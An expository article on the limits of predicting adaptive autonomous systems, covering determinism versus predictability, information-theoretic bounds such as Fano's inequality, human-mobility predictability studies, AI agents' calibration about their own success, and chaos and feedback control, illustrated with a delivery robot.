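# Limits on predicting the behaviour of adaptive autonomous systems, including self-prediction

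## What it means to predict an adaptive autonomous system

An adaptive autonomous system's actions depend on its own inner state as well as its present input, and its way of choosing changes with experience. Animals, people and learning machines are examples. Philosophers of free will have long asked how far such systems can be predicted, and engineers face the same question in practice. Prediction is difficult because small differences grow, some calculations have no shortcut, nobody can see some inner states, past behaviour only partly reveals goals, and a prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Some of these obstacles limit every predictor, while others limit only those in a poor position to predict. Telling them apart requires knowing what the system consists of, who is predicting it, and what kind of prediction they are trying to make.

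### The parts of the system

Researchers in artificial life were using the term by the early 1990s. In her 1994 survey, *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, Maes calls an agent autonomous if it decides for itself how to relate its sensor data to its motor commands, and adaptive if it gets better at achieving its goals with experience. She treats adaptivity as a continuum, from coping with small, short-lived changes in the surroundings to making lasting changes in behaviour. Prediction depends less on whether the system improves than on whether it changes, since a robot that picks up a bad habit is as hard to predict as one that picks up a good habit. The definition above therefore requires only that experience change how the system chooses.

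The example throughout is a delivery robot that carries parcels from the mailroom of an office building. Delivery robots are a stock example in Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. The robot's *inputs* are camera images and delivery orders. Its *actions* are movements, such as turning left or right at the junction outside the mailroom. Its *inner state* is everything it has stored that affects what it does next, including its battery charge, the open orders, and where it left a parcel while fetching a key. Its *policy* is the rule that maps inner state and inputs to actions. A left turn at the junction leads through the main corridor, and a right turn leads round by the loading bay. The robot keeps an estimate of the travel time for each route. It takes the route with the lower estimate on nine trips out of ten, and takes the other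 route on the tenth to keep its estimate up to date.

The *update rule* makes the robot adaptive. After each trip, the robot moves its estimate for the route it took one fifth of the way towards the trip's actual time. Suppose its estimates are 4 minutes for the corridor and 5 for the loading bay, and then a fire drill fills the corridor, so that a trip through it takes 11 minutes. The corridor estimate rises to 4 + (11 − 4)/5 = 5.4 minutes. The next morning, given the same parcel, order and camera image, the robot turns right nine times in ten, whereas before the drill it turned left nine times in ten.

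In symbols, with $s_t$ for the inner state at step $t$, $x_t$ for the input, $a_t$ for the action and $\pi_t$ for the policy:

$$a_t \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid s_t, x_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = \text{remember}(s_t, x_t), \qquad \pi_{t+1} = \text{update}(\pi_t, s_t, x_t, a_t, r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the result of the action, in this case the travel time, and $\sim$ means that the system draws its action from a probability distribution. A policy that always gives one action probability 1 is deterministic. The first two rules follow Poole and Mackworth's section *Agents and Environments*, which has a "command function" in place of the policy and a "belief state" in place of the inner state.

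The line between state and policy is partly a matter of convention. Poole and Mackworth let the belief state include estimates of how good each action is. Under that definition, the robot's two travel times are part of its state, and the robot follows a single fixed rule over a larger state. Both descriptions fit the same machine, and under either one, a predictor who does not know the current estimates does not know which option the robot favours.

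A fixed thermostat, by contrast, has a policy but no rule for updating it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives one such policy, which turns the heater on if the room is below 70°F and off otherwise. The thermostat can also have a simple inner state, and Poole and Mackworth, in *Agent Design Space*, allow it two belief states, "off" and "heating". In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) imagine someone altering the heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat would carry on as before, although designers who knew of the alteration would have built a different one. The paper defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently, so the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with its design process is. It applies the same distinction to machine learning,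 where the training process adapts but the policy it produces generally does not once its developers have frozen it.

A delivery robot whose engineers have switched off its learning is no more adaptive than a fixed-rule thermostat, however much it remembers about keys and parcels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a thermostat that does adapt. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random and learns its 70°F rule by trial and error. During that learning, a forecast based on last week's behaviour will be wrong.

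### Determinism and predictability

Physical laws govern a robot's parts, which can suggest that the robot must be predictable. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic statement of this idea in *Essay on probabilities*, first published in 1814. He regarded the present state of the universe as the effect of its earlier state and the cause of the next. He then imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the position of every thing, and that can analyse all these data. Nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to this intelligence. Laplace held that a molecule of air moves as regularly as a planet, and that the only difference between the two is our ignorance.

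The passage conflates two claims, *determinism* and *predictability*. Determinism is the claim that the present state of the world and the laws of nature fix everything that happens afterwards. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write this as $U_t = f_L(U_0)$, where the function $f_L$ maps the state of the universe at a starting time to its state at any later time. They require $f_L$ to be law-like, because even in a world full of chance one could write down, after the fact, some function that pairs earlier states with later ones. Predictability is the claim that some predictor can find out that future before it happens. Unlike determinism, it depends on what the predictor knows and can compute as well as on the world.

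Atmanspacher's *Determinism Is Ontic, Determinability Is Epistemic* distinguishes a physical system's actual state from the state as somebody knows it. The actual state corresponds to a single point in the space of possible states and follows a single path. The known state is a probability distribution over a region of that space, and it evolves as a bundle of paths. Determinism concerns the single path, but a predictor has only the bundle, which may not stay narrow even if the system is deterministic.

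The robot's exploratory trips show that behaviour can be determined in advance and still be unpredictable to some observers. Suppose the robot picks these trips with a pseudorandom number generator, which computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. The seed and the program then determine every pick. An engineer who knows both, and how many numbers the robot has used so far, can predict which trips will be exploratory, but a mailroom clerk who has only watched the robot can do little better than estimate that about one in ten will be. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) generalises the point by defining unpredictability relative to a family of predictors with limited data, memory and computation, because some phenomena look unpredictable only until somebody finds a better method.

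If the generator were replaced with a device that amplifies genuine physical chance, if there is such a thing, the engineer would lose the advantage, because no method can do better than the true odds. For a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the best possible forecast is a 70 per cent chance of heads. Anyone could still predict that a parcel sent at nine will arrive by noon, because both routes take a few minutes. The robot's future is open in its details but quite predictable in what the office cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* concludes more generally that, for human beings and other finite predictors, determinism and predictability "are simply not logically connected at all."

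A second reason determinism helps a predictor less than it seems to is that only the state of the whole world fixes the future, and the robot's state is a small part of that. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman stays outdoors a little longer because a bright star has caught her eye. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix her decision, because the starlight had not yet reached the solar system. A predictor would have needed the state of everything within a light-month. Similarly, a furniture van that left another city at dawn will block the robot's loading bay at ten, and even a complete record of the robot's memory and circuits contains no information about the van.

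### Three predictors

Laplace's intelligence is the model for the *non-interacting predictor*, an idealised being that knows the full state and the laws and never affects the system. Rummens and Cuypers place it outside the universe and call what it can do "external predictability". The idea helps to locate the source of a failed prediction. If even this predictor could not say which way the robot will turn, then the full state and the laws do not determine the turn. If it could say and the mailroom clerk cannot, the cause is the clerk's limited information, limited computing power, or effect on the robot.

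The clerk is an *outside observer*, separate from the robot, but also an *embedded* predictor, because both are in the same world. Rummens and Cuypers stress that a prediction made inside the world is itself a physical event. When the clerk writes "left" on a slip of paper in a deterministic world, the earlier state of that world has already fixed both the word and the turn the robot will make, but nothing guarantees that the two agree. Writing the prediction also has effects, which are usually negligible. An astronomer calculating Jupiter's orbit, for example, can ignore the gravitational pull of the calculation. But the effects matter if the robot reads the slip. If someone has built it to do the opposite of whatever it reads, any prediction the clerk shows to the robot will be wrong.

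An embedded predictor also cannot know everything that Laplace's intelligence knows, even with unlimited time and computing power. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) argues that the world could not contain a "natural oracle", a part of the world that can predict the entire future from knowledge of the past. However long a list of past events is, Newton's equations allow a world that contains every event on the list plus one more body, whose pull changes what happens next. The list fixes the future only when combined with the information that it is complete, and a predictor that collects facts one place at a time never obtains that information. Relativity adds another obstacle, because some of what will influence an event even a moment ahead is too far away for any signal from it to have reached the predictor yet.

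This is a strong result about a very demanding task. Ismael's oracle and the embedded predictor that Rummens and Cuypers define must each predict *all* future events, so each fails if it misses even one. The clerk only wants to know about one turn at one junction, and hardly anything that could arrive from beyond the building in the next ten seconds would affect that turn.

The remaining predictor is the system itself. Simple forms of *self-prediction* are already routine. The robot's screen might read "arriving in 6 minutes", and many machine-learning systems attach a confidence estimate to their outputs, which *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* counts as a way for a system to predict its own success. Unlike the clerk, the robot has direct access to its travel-time estimates and its seed. But its forecasting uses the same processor and memory as the behaviour it is forecasting, and the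 forecast will almost certainly affect the robot.

The literature uses the word "external" for two different predictors. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) use "external observers" to mean people outside the *agent*, who can see what it does and what follows but not the mechanisms inside it or behind its environment. Rummens and Cuypers use "external" to mean outside the *universe*, with perfect knowledge of everything in it. The mailroom clerk is external in the first sense, but Rummens and Cuypers would call the clerk embedded. A reader who confuses the two senses could mistake a theorem about people with almost no inside knowledge for one about a being that knows everything, or the reverse.

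### Kinds of prediction

Predictions also differ in their *target* (what they are about), *resolution* (how finely they describe it) and *horizon* (how far ahead they reach). Suppose that on an ordinary morning the robot's estimates are 4 minutes for the corridor and 5 for the loading bay, and the clerk, who has watched it for months, wants to predict something about its next trip.

The most ambitious forecast names the robot's exact next action, such as a left turn. On mornings like this one, that forecast will be wrong about one time in ten, and more watching will hardly improve it. The clerk can instead give a probability for each action, 90 per cent for left and 10 per cent for right. This forecast is as good as the clerk's information allows, and it matches the robot's policy. Bellot and colleagues also model an AI system as sampling its decision from a policy. An observer can therefore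 know a policy perfectly and still be wrong about individual trips.

An observer can sometimes predict what a system will not do without being able to predict what it will do. A robot on wheels, for example, will not use the stairs. Bellot and colleagues formalise this idea by assuming that an agent picks the action rated best by its world model, meaning the beliefs about causes and effects that guide its choices. An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if at least one action comes out worse than some alternative under every world model that fits its past behaviour. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every action but one. The two notions are equivalent when there are only two possible actions, because ruling out one leaves the other. When there are twenty, weak predictability may rule out only one, but it may still be very useful if the actions ruled out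 are the dangerous ones.

The clerk can also forecast that the parcel will reach its room by noon, without forecasting the actions that get it there. This outcome is nearly certain, even though the turn at the junction is not, because both routes lead to the room in good time. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives a similar example of a self-driving car that is free to choose its route and driving style on a foggy mountain trip, while its passengers want to know only whether they will arrive safely. Some systems are much easier to predict from their goals than from their mechanisms. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a falling stone, which is easier to predict with Newtonian physics than by supposing that it "wants" to reach the ground, with the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of that network is a huge list of apparently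 arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. An ordinary player can't use the short description to predict the next move, but can use it to predict who is likely to win.

Sometimes a system's actions are easier to predict than their outcomes. The clerk may see the robot's left indicator blinking and be certain it will turn left, but the parcel may still come back at noon because the recipient has locked the door and gone home.

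Finally, the clerk can predict what the robot *would* do under a stated condition, for example if builders closed the corridor. The forecast must also specify whether the robot knows about the condition. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares on icy ground. It reaches the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30, so a mouse that has learned these odds goes right. If the probability that the cheese is on the right then changes to 0.1, a mouse that has had enough trials to learn of the change goes left and still succeeds 70 per cent of the time, while one that has not keeps going right and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Similarly, a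 robot whose map shows the closure will turn right at the junction, and a robot without that information will probably turn left, meet the barrier and come back.

Accurate predictions of a system's behaviour under ordinary conditions may not help to predict its behaviour under new ones. Bellot and colleagues describe an AI system that chooses between two treatments for patients and has correctly learned the effects of both. They ask what it would choose for patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed value. Two world models fit everything an observer has seen of the system, but it would prefer the first treatment for these patients under one model and the second treatment under the other. The observer cannot determine which model the system has by further observing the original patients.

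## How predictability is measured

In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a small program he wrote for a class at Berkeley. A person types "f" or "d" repeatedly, and the program guesses each key before the person presses it. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, because most people do not know how to type randomly. They alternate between the keys too often. Pearce's *Aaronson Oracle* explains a simple web version that uses arrow keys. This version finds each earlier occurrence of the person's last four keys, counts which key came next, and guesses the more frequent one.

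### Six conditions behind a score

The 70 per cent figure depends on this program and the rules of the game as well as on people, and changing any of six conditions could change it.

The *target* is the next key. The number of "f"s in the next hundred presses would be a different target with its own score, and so would a list of the actions a system will avoid, as in weak predictability. The *resolution* is two options, so blind guessing scores 50 per cent. On a keyboard of 26 letters, a score of 70 per cent would be far more impressive. The *horizon* is one press. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's predictable horizon as the average time ahead that a forecast can reach before its accuracy drops below a required level. If farmers need weather forecasts that are right 80 per cent of the time, and forecasts stay that accurate for ten days, the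 predictable horizon is ten days and a monthly forecast is of no use to them.

The *observer's information* is only the person's earlier presses, and the *computation* is a table of counts. The program predicted one of Aaronson's students exactly 50 per cent of the time, and he explained that he "just used his free will". But the score shows only that the program found no pattern with this information and computation. It would probably do no better against a student who pressed "f" for every odd digit of pi and "d" for every even one, though a friend who knew the trick could predict every press.

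The last condition is *disclosure*, meaning whether the system learns of the prediction. Aaronson knew exactly how his own program worked but could not beat it, because using that knowledge would have meant keeping all the counts in his head. If the screen had shown him each guess in advance, he could have pressed the other key every time and reduced the program's accuracy to zero.

### Scoring a forecast

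*Accuracy* is the share of forecasts that turn out right. For $n$ forecasts $\hat{y}_i$ and outcomes $y_i$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A high accuracy may take no skill. On ordinary mornings the mailroom clerk can say "left" before every trip and be right nine times in ten, without foreseeing a single exploratory trip.

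Accuracy also ignores how sure the forecaster was. A forecaster is well *calibrated* if the things to which they give an 80 per cent chance happen about 80 per cent of the time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this by sorting forecasts into bins of similar confidence and averaging the gaps:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\bigr|.$$

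Here $n_b$ of the $N$ forecasts fall in bin $b$, $\bar{c}_b$ is their average confidence, and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share that came true. The clerk who says "90 per cent left" before every trip has almost no calibration error. The engineer who knows the seed and correctly says "100 per cent left" or "100 per cent right" each time also has almost none, so calibration alone cannot distinguish the two.

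*Log loss* can. It depends on the probability $q_i(y_i)$ that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 q_i(y_i).$$

This formula gives a larger penalty, in bits, the less likely the forecaster thought the outcome was. The engineer's loss is zero and the clerk's averages 0.47 bits per trip. A clerk who overconfidently says "99 per cent left" averages 0.68, and one who says "100 per cent left" has an infinite loss on the first exploratory trip. All three clerks are 90 per cent accurate. The *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is a milder alternative. Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief.

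Even a perfect forecast of a chance event has an expected loss above zero. For a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the best possible Brier score as 0.21 and the best possible log loss as 0.61 using natural logarithms, or 0.881 bits.

### Entropy, predictive information and Fano's bound

That minimum log loss is the *entropy* of the coin, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$. For a sequence of actions, the relevant quantity is the *entropy rate*:

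$$h = \lim_{n\to\infty} H(X_n \mid X_{n-1}, \ldots, X_1).$$

This is the average uncertainty about the next step that remains after making the best possible use of the whole past. The formula assumes that the process is stationary, meaning its statistics do not change over time.

A low entropy rate does not mean that the past is informative, because a system that always does the same thing leaves nothing to learn. Bialek and Tishby, in *Predictive Information*, measure instead how much the past reveals about the future:

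$$I_{\text{pred}} = H(\text{future}) - H(\text{future} \mid \text{past}).$$

Predictive information is the *mutual information* between past and future, meaning how much knowing the past reduces uncertainty about the future. A fair coin has the maximum entropy rate of 1 bit per toss and no predictive information. A light that alternates strictly between on and off has an entropy rate of zero, but its past carries 1 bit of information about its future because it shows which of the two phases the light is in. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby found that predictive information can behave in three ways as the observation period grows. It can stay finite, as with the light. It can grow logarithmically, as when an observer gradually learns a coin's bias from its tosses. Or it can grow faster, as a power of the observation time, when the pattern is too complex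 to describe with any fixed number of parameters.

*Fano's inequality* connects entropy to accuracy. Suppose a predictor chooses among $N$ options and is right a fraction $\Pi$ of the time. Then

$$H(X_n \mid \text{past}) \le H_b(\Pi) + (1-\Pi)\log_2(N-1),$$

where $H_b(\Pi) = -\Pi\log_2\Pi - (1-\Pi)\log_2(1-\Pi)$ is the entropy of a coin with bias $\Pi$. The reasoning is simple. Someone who has the prediction can work out what happened by learning whether it was right and, if it was wrong, which of the other $N-1$ options occurred. The answer to the first question is worth at most $H_b(\Pi)$ bits. The second comes up only in the fraction $1-\Pi$ of cases and is worth at most $\log_2(N-1)$ bits each time.

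With two keys, learning that the guess was wrong already identifies the key, so the second term vanishes. For a program that is right 70 per cent of the time,

$$H_b(0.7) = 0.7 \times 0.515 + 0.3 \times 1.737 = 0.881.$$

Given the past, the uncertainty about each press is therefore at most 0.881 bits. If the person uses both keys equally often, the past provides at least 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits of information about each press, which is surprisingly little given how well the program seems to anticipate the person.

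The true uncertainty may be well below 0.881 bits. For example, a person might follow an obvious pattern on 40 per cent of presses and toss a fair coin for the rest. The program would correctly predict all of the patterned presses and half of the random ones, which again makes 70 per cent, but the uncertainty would be only 0.6 bits per press. If the person follows a rule too long for a four-key memory to detect, there may be no uncertainty at all.

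### The limit on predicting where people go

Fano's inequality can also be used in the other direction, to turn an estimate of the entropy rate into a ceiling on anyone's accuracy. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song et al. (2010) used it to estimate how well people's past movements could predict their whereabouts. They took three months of billing records from 50,000 mobile phone users and divided them into hours. The record of each call gave the nearest tower, which served about 3 square kilometres on average. A typical user made no call in about 70 per cent of the hours, so Song et al. dropped the 5,000 users with the most gaps, estimated how gaps affect entropy, and extrapolated to a complete record.

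A person moving at random among 64 locations, a typical number in these data, would leave 6 bits of uncertainty every hour. Given the order and timing of their visits, real people left only about 0.8 bits, equivalent to a random choice between $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$ places. Putting 0.8 bits and 64 locations into Fano's formula gives a ceiling of about 93 per cent: at $\Pi = 0.93$ the first term is 0.37 and the second is $0.07 \times \log_2 63 = 0.42$, which add up to about 0.8. The ceiling was much the same for people who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres as for those who stayed within about ten.

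No algorithm in the study was right 93 per cent of the time. Guessing each user's most common location for that hour of the week was right about 70 per cent of the time, and about 90 per cent at night. But practical methods can come close to such ceilings. In *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, Lu, Wetter and colleagues calculated a ceiling of 88 per cent for 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire. Their models, which predict a person's location from their most recent locations, were right at least 87 per cent of the time.

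The 93 per cent figure applies to hourly forecasts of areas the size of a phone tower's reach. In *A Refined Limit on the Predictability of Human Mobility*, Smith, Wieser and colleagues (2014) recalculated the ceiling at many resolutions from the GPS tracks of 42 people. They also changed $N$. Song et al. had counted every place a person ever visited, but nobody can reach all of those places in one step. Smith and colleagues instead used the largest number of places to which the person had ever moved directly from any single place. This lowers the ceiling because fewer alternatives have to account for the same entropy.

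| Size of area | Every 5 minutes: original method | Every 5 minutes: reachable places only | Every hour: original method | Every hour: reachable places only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40.5 km² | 97.7% | 96.9% | 87.3% | 84.1% |
| 2.5 km² | 96.0% | 94.2% | 81.5% | 74.4% |
| 0.16 km² | 93.1% | 89.2% | 74.2% | 58.6% |

For areas about 50 metres across, the tighter ceiling was 57 per cent even at five-minute steps. For areas about 25 metres across and hourly steps, it was 23 per cent, although only seven people had enough data for that figure.

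Using the original method at resolutions like those of Song et al., Smith and colleagues found an upper limit of 81 to 86 per cent, compared with Song et al.'s 93. They attribute the difference mainly to their choice of data, which covered only journeys and so left out long periods when people stay put. *On Predictability of Time Series* (2018) likewise attributes limits above 90 per cent mostly to people staying where they are. While someone is asleep at home, for example, an hourly forecast of "no change" is always right. Predicting where someone will go when they next move is a different task, and for many purposes a more useful one.

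Published ceilings also differ. The weak point in the method is the entropy rate, which researchers estimate from how often stretches of the record repeat earlier ones. The estimate is reliable only for a long record of a stationary process, and an adaptive system may not produce such a record. If a delivery robot changed its preferred route halfway through the year, its old and new habits would each have their own ceiling, and a single estimate for the year would be a misleading average of the two. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) instead attributes the disagreement to the use of Fano's inequality, which it claims assumes a Markov process, in which the next step depends only on the current state. The inequality in fact holds for any process.

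### Information that a limited observer can use

Entropy and Fano's bound describe a predictor with unlimited computing power. If the engineer gives the clerk the seed of the robot's random number generator and the count of numbers used so far, then in Claude Shannon's classical theory this information removes all 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the next trip is exploratory. But the clerk cannot run the generator by hand, so he or she can predict the trip no better than before.

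Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure what the slip is worth to a particular observer. They start from a *predictive family* $\mathcal{V}$, the set of forecasting rules that the observer is able to use, and define

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f[x](y)\bigr].$$

This is the lowest average log loss that the observer can reach in predicting $Y$ from $X$ with the rules in $\mathcal{V}$. The *V-information* that $X$ carries about $Y$ is how much having $X$ reduces the observer's lowest achievable loss. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. For the clerk, $\mathcal{V}$ contains only what a person can work out at a desk, and the slip's V-information is practically zero.

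If the engineer runs the generator and writes "exploratory" or "normal" on the slip, the usable information it gives the clerk rises to 0.47 bits. Computation has created usable information, which is impossible in Shannon's theory, where processing a message can never make it more informative. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted coded messages. In Shannon's sense, these already contain information about the enemy's plans, but a reader learns nothing until someone decrypts them.

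V-information is an average, so an input that usually helps can still mislead in a particular case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a single-case version, which compares the probability an observer gave to the actual outcome with and without the input. Suppose the clerk gives a right turn a 10 per cent chance, lowers that to 1 per cent after seeing the left indicator blinking, and then the robot turns right. The indicator's value for that trip was $\log_2(0.01/0.10) = -3.3$ bits.

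A limited observer may face a lot of noise, a lot of learnable pattern, or both, and a single figure for the remaining uncertainty does not tell them apart. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the two. Among all programs $P$ that run within a time limit $T$, they take the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 1/P(X)\bigr],$$

the length of the program plus its average log loss on the data. The loss of this best program is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that looks random to the observer. Its length is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that the observer can extract. A good pseudorandom generator illustrates the split. If it stretches a seed of 100 bits into a million, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 100 bits, because the seed fixes everything. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to feasible computations,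 the time-bounded entropy is nearly the full million and the epiplexity is close to zero. There is a great deal to be surprised by and almost nothing to learn. In a chaotic system or a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that update by simple rules), by contrast, a limited observer may lose track of the exact state and still learn regularities at a coarser level.

How much structure an observer has left to learn from data depends on what it already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes a risk model that learns about market crises from a deterministic simulator. A learner that sees only the simulated price paths has structure to discover in them. If it also has the simulator's code, there can be almost none left to discover.

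### Foreseeing when a system will fail

When the target is a system's success rather than its exact actions, an average success rate does not show how predictable that success is. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six hypothetical self-driving systems, A to F, all with an average performance of 62.5 per cent. System A's performance depends on how winding the road is, and system B's on how thick the fog is. Forecasting the performance of C and D requires knowing both. E and F show no simple pattern in relation to either factor.

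Suppose for simplicity that each trip either succeeds or fails, and that A fails on every road that is too winding and on no others. A passenger who knows only the average would forecast a 62.5 per cent chance of success every time and get a Brier score of 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.23. A passenger who looks at the map could get a perfect score of 0 for system A and avoid the trips that would fail. With E or F, the map might not improve the forecast at all.

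In symbols, the framework's *unpredictability* is the average penalty of the best predictor within a budget $b$:

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}_b} \mathbb{E}\bigl[S(\hat{p}(V \mid \text{situation}),\, v)\bigr].$$

Here $V$ is how well the system does, $v$ is the actual result, $S$ is a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, and $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the family of predictors within that budget. The ranking depends on the budget. A is more predictable than C if the predictor may use only one feature of the road, but both are predictable if it may use two.

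Minimising unpredictability alone is a poor goal, since a car that crashes on every trip is perfectly predictable. The paper therefore weighs unpredictability against performance and looks for the conditions under which a system is both good enough and predictable enough to use. One example comes from a 2022 experiment in which GPT-3 models reformatted data. A small separate model predicted their success in advance, and refusing tasks with less than a 1 per cent predicted chance of success avoided 46 per cent of the failures but also lost 1.5 per cent of the correct answers. Another example comes from a competition in which AI agents navigated a virtual arena for rewards. Forecasts based on each agent's average success had a Brier score of 0.176. Adding the reward's size, distance and position improved this only to 0.154, so most of the predictable variation depended on which agent was playing.

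Rabanser and colleagues measured how well more recent agents predict their own success. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench. After each task, the agent rated how confident it was that it had succeeded. This forecast is easier than the passenger's because the agent has already seen its own work.

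Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models. *Discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. An agent that succeeds on 62.5 per cent of tasks and always reports 62.5 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all, so a user can't tell from its reports which tasks to check. The GAIA result is discouraging because discrimination is more useful than calibration for deciding when to trust an agent.

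Some apparent overconfidence came from errors in the tests. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, and an agent that assigns high confidence to a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Calibration scores rose when the researchers removed the faulty tasks.

They also ran every task five times and measured how consistently each agent succeeded or failed. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of successful runs on a task, its consistency is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, which is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Four successes in five give 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The researchers had switched off deliberate randomness where the model's settings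 allowed it. Some of the remaining variation can come from details such as how many other requests a server is handling, which can change how numbers are rounded inside the model. A user who knows the task and the model, but not the state of the server, cannot foresee those differences.

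## Chaos, undecidability and computation without shortcuts

A forecaster who knows every rule that governs a system can still fail to predict it. If the system is chaotic, small errors in the starting data can grow until they make the forecast useless. A question about the system's behaviour may be undecidable, meaning that no general method can answer every question of that kind. The system may also be computationally irreducible, meaning that calculating what it will do takes as long as the events themselves. These limits apply to the weather and to very simple programs as well as to agents. Each rules out much less prediction than writers on free will and autonomy often suggest when they cite these limits as reasons why agents must be unpredictable.

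### The horizon of a chaotic system

Suppose two copies of a system start in almost the same state, a small distance $\delta$ apart. If the system is *chaotic*, the gap between the copies grows exponentially, at an average rate $\lambda$ called the Lyapunov exponent:

$$\text{gap}(t) \approx \delta e^{\lambda t}.$$

One copy can stand for the real system and the other for a forecaster's model of it, which starts slightly wrong because no measurement is exact. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of $\Delta$, the forecast is useful until the time $T$ at which $\delta e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$. Solving for $T$ gives the horizon:

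$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

Suppose a balloon is drifting in air for which $\lambda$ is 1 per day, and its owner wants to know its position to within 100 kilometres. If the starting measurement is off by 1 kilometre, the horizon is ln 100 = 4.6 days. Reducing that error to 1 metre extends the horizon by ln 1000 = 6.9 days, to 11.5 days, and another thousandfold reduction, to 1 millimetre, would add only another 6.9 days. A thirty-day forecast would require a starting error of about 9 nanometres. Better measurement would extend the horizon far more if the error grew each day only by an amount equal to the starting error. A starting error of 1 kilometre would then give a horizon of 99 days, and one of 1 metre would give a horizon of more than 270 years.

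The formula is an approximation that assumes the forecaster's equations are correct and the gap is still small compared with the system's whole range of movement. The gap cannot keep growing exponentially as it approaches that range. Under those assumptions, chaos rules out detailed forecasts far beyond $T$ for anyone whose measurements are imperfect. It does not limit a non-interacting predictor such as Laplace's intelligence, for which $\delta$ is zero and the horizon infinite. Nor does it rule out statistical forecasts. The owner who cannot say where the balloon will be in thirty days may still know from old records how often the wind blows from the west in June.

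Adaptive systems need not be chaotic. Suppose two copies of the delivery robot have different travel-time estimates for the corridor, then make the same corridor trips in the same times. Each trip moves both estimates one fifth of the way towards the time it took, so the gap between them shrinks to four fifths. After ten trips, about a tenth of it is left. But even a small gap can change which route a robot chooses. If the estimate for the loading bay is 5 minutes, a robot with a corridor estimate of 4.99 will usually turn left and one with an estimate of 5.01 will usually turn right. The two robots then meet different traffic and learn different things.

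### Predictable outcomes from unpredictable disturbances

A system that keeps measuring and correcting its own errors can produce a predictable outcome in chaotic surroundings. Suppose the robot must follow a painted line, but a bad wheel doubles any sideways error every second, and chaotic draughts from the ventilation push it up to 1 centimetre further off each second. Without steering, the doubling alone turns an error of 1 millimetre into about a metre in ten seconds.

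Now let the robot measure its error $e_t$ every second and steer back by 1.8 times that amount. With $w_t$ for the push from the draughts,

$$e_{t+1} = 2e_t - 1.8e_t + w_t = 0.2e_t + w_t.$$

Each second, a fifth of the old error remains and the draughts add at most 1 centimetre. A robot that starts on the line therefore stays within 1.25 centimetres of it, because 0.2 × 1.25 + 1 = 1.25. If the camera misjudges the error by up to 2 millimetres, the bound rises to 1.7 centimetres. We can therefore predict that the robot will be within 2 centimetres of the line an hour from now, even though we can't forecast the draughts that far ahead.

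This works because the robot takes a new measurement before the old one becomes useless, so it never needs a long forecast. The correction must also be strong enough, because a draught too powerful for the motors would still push the robot off course.

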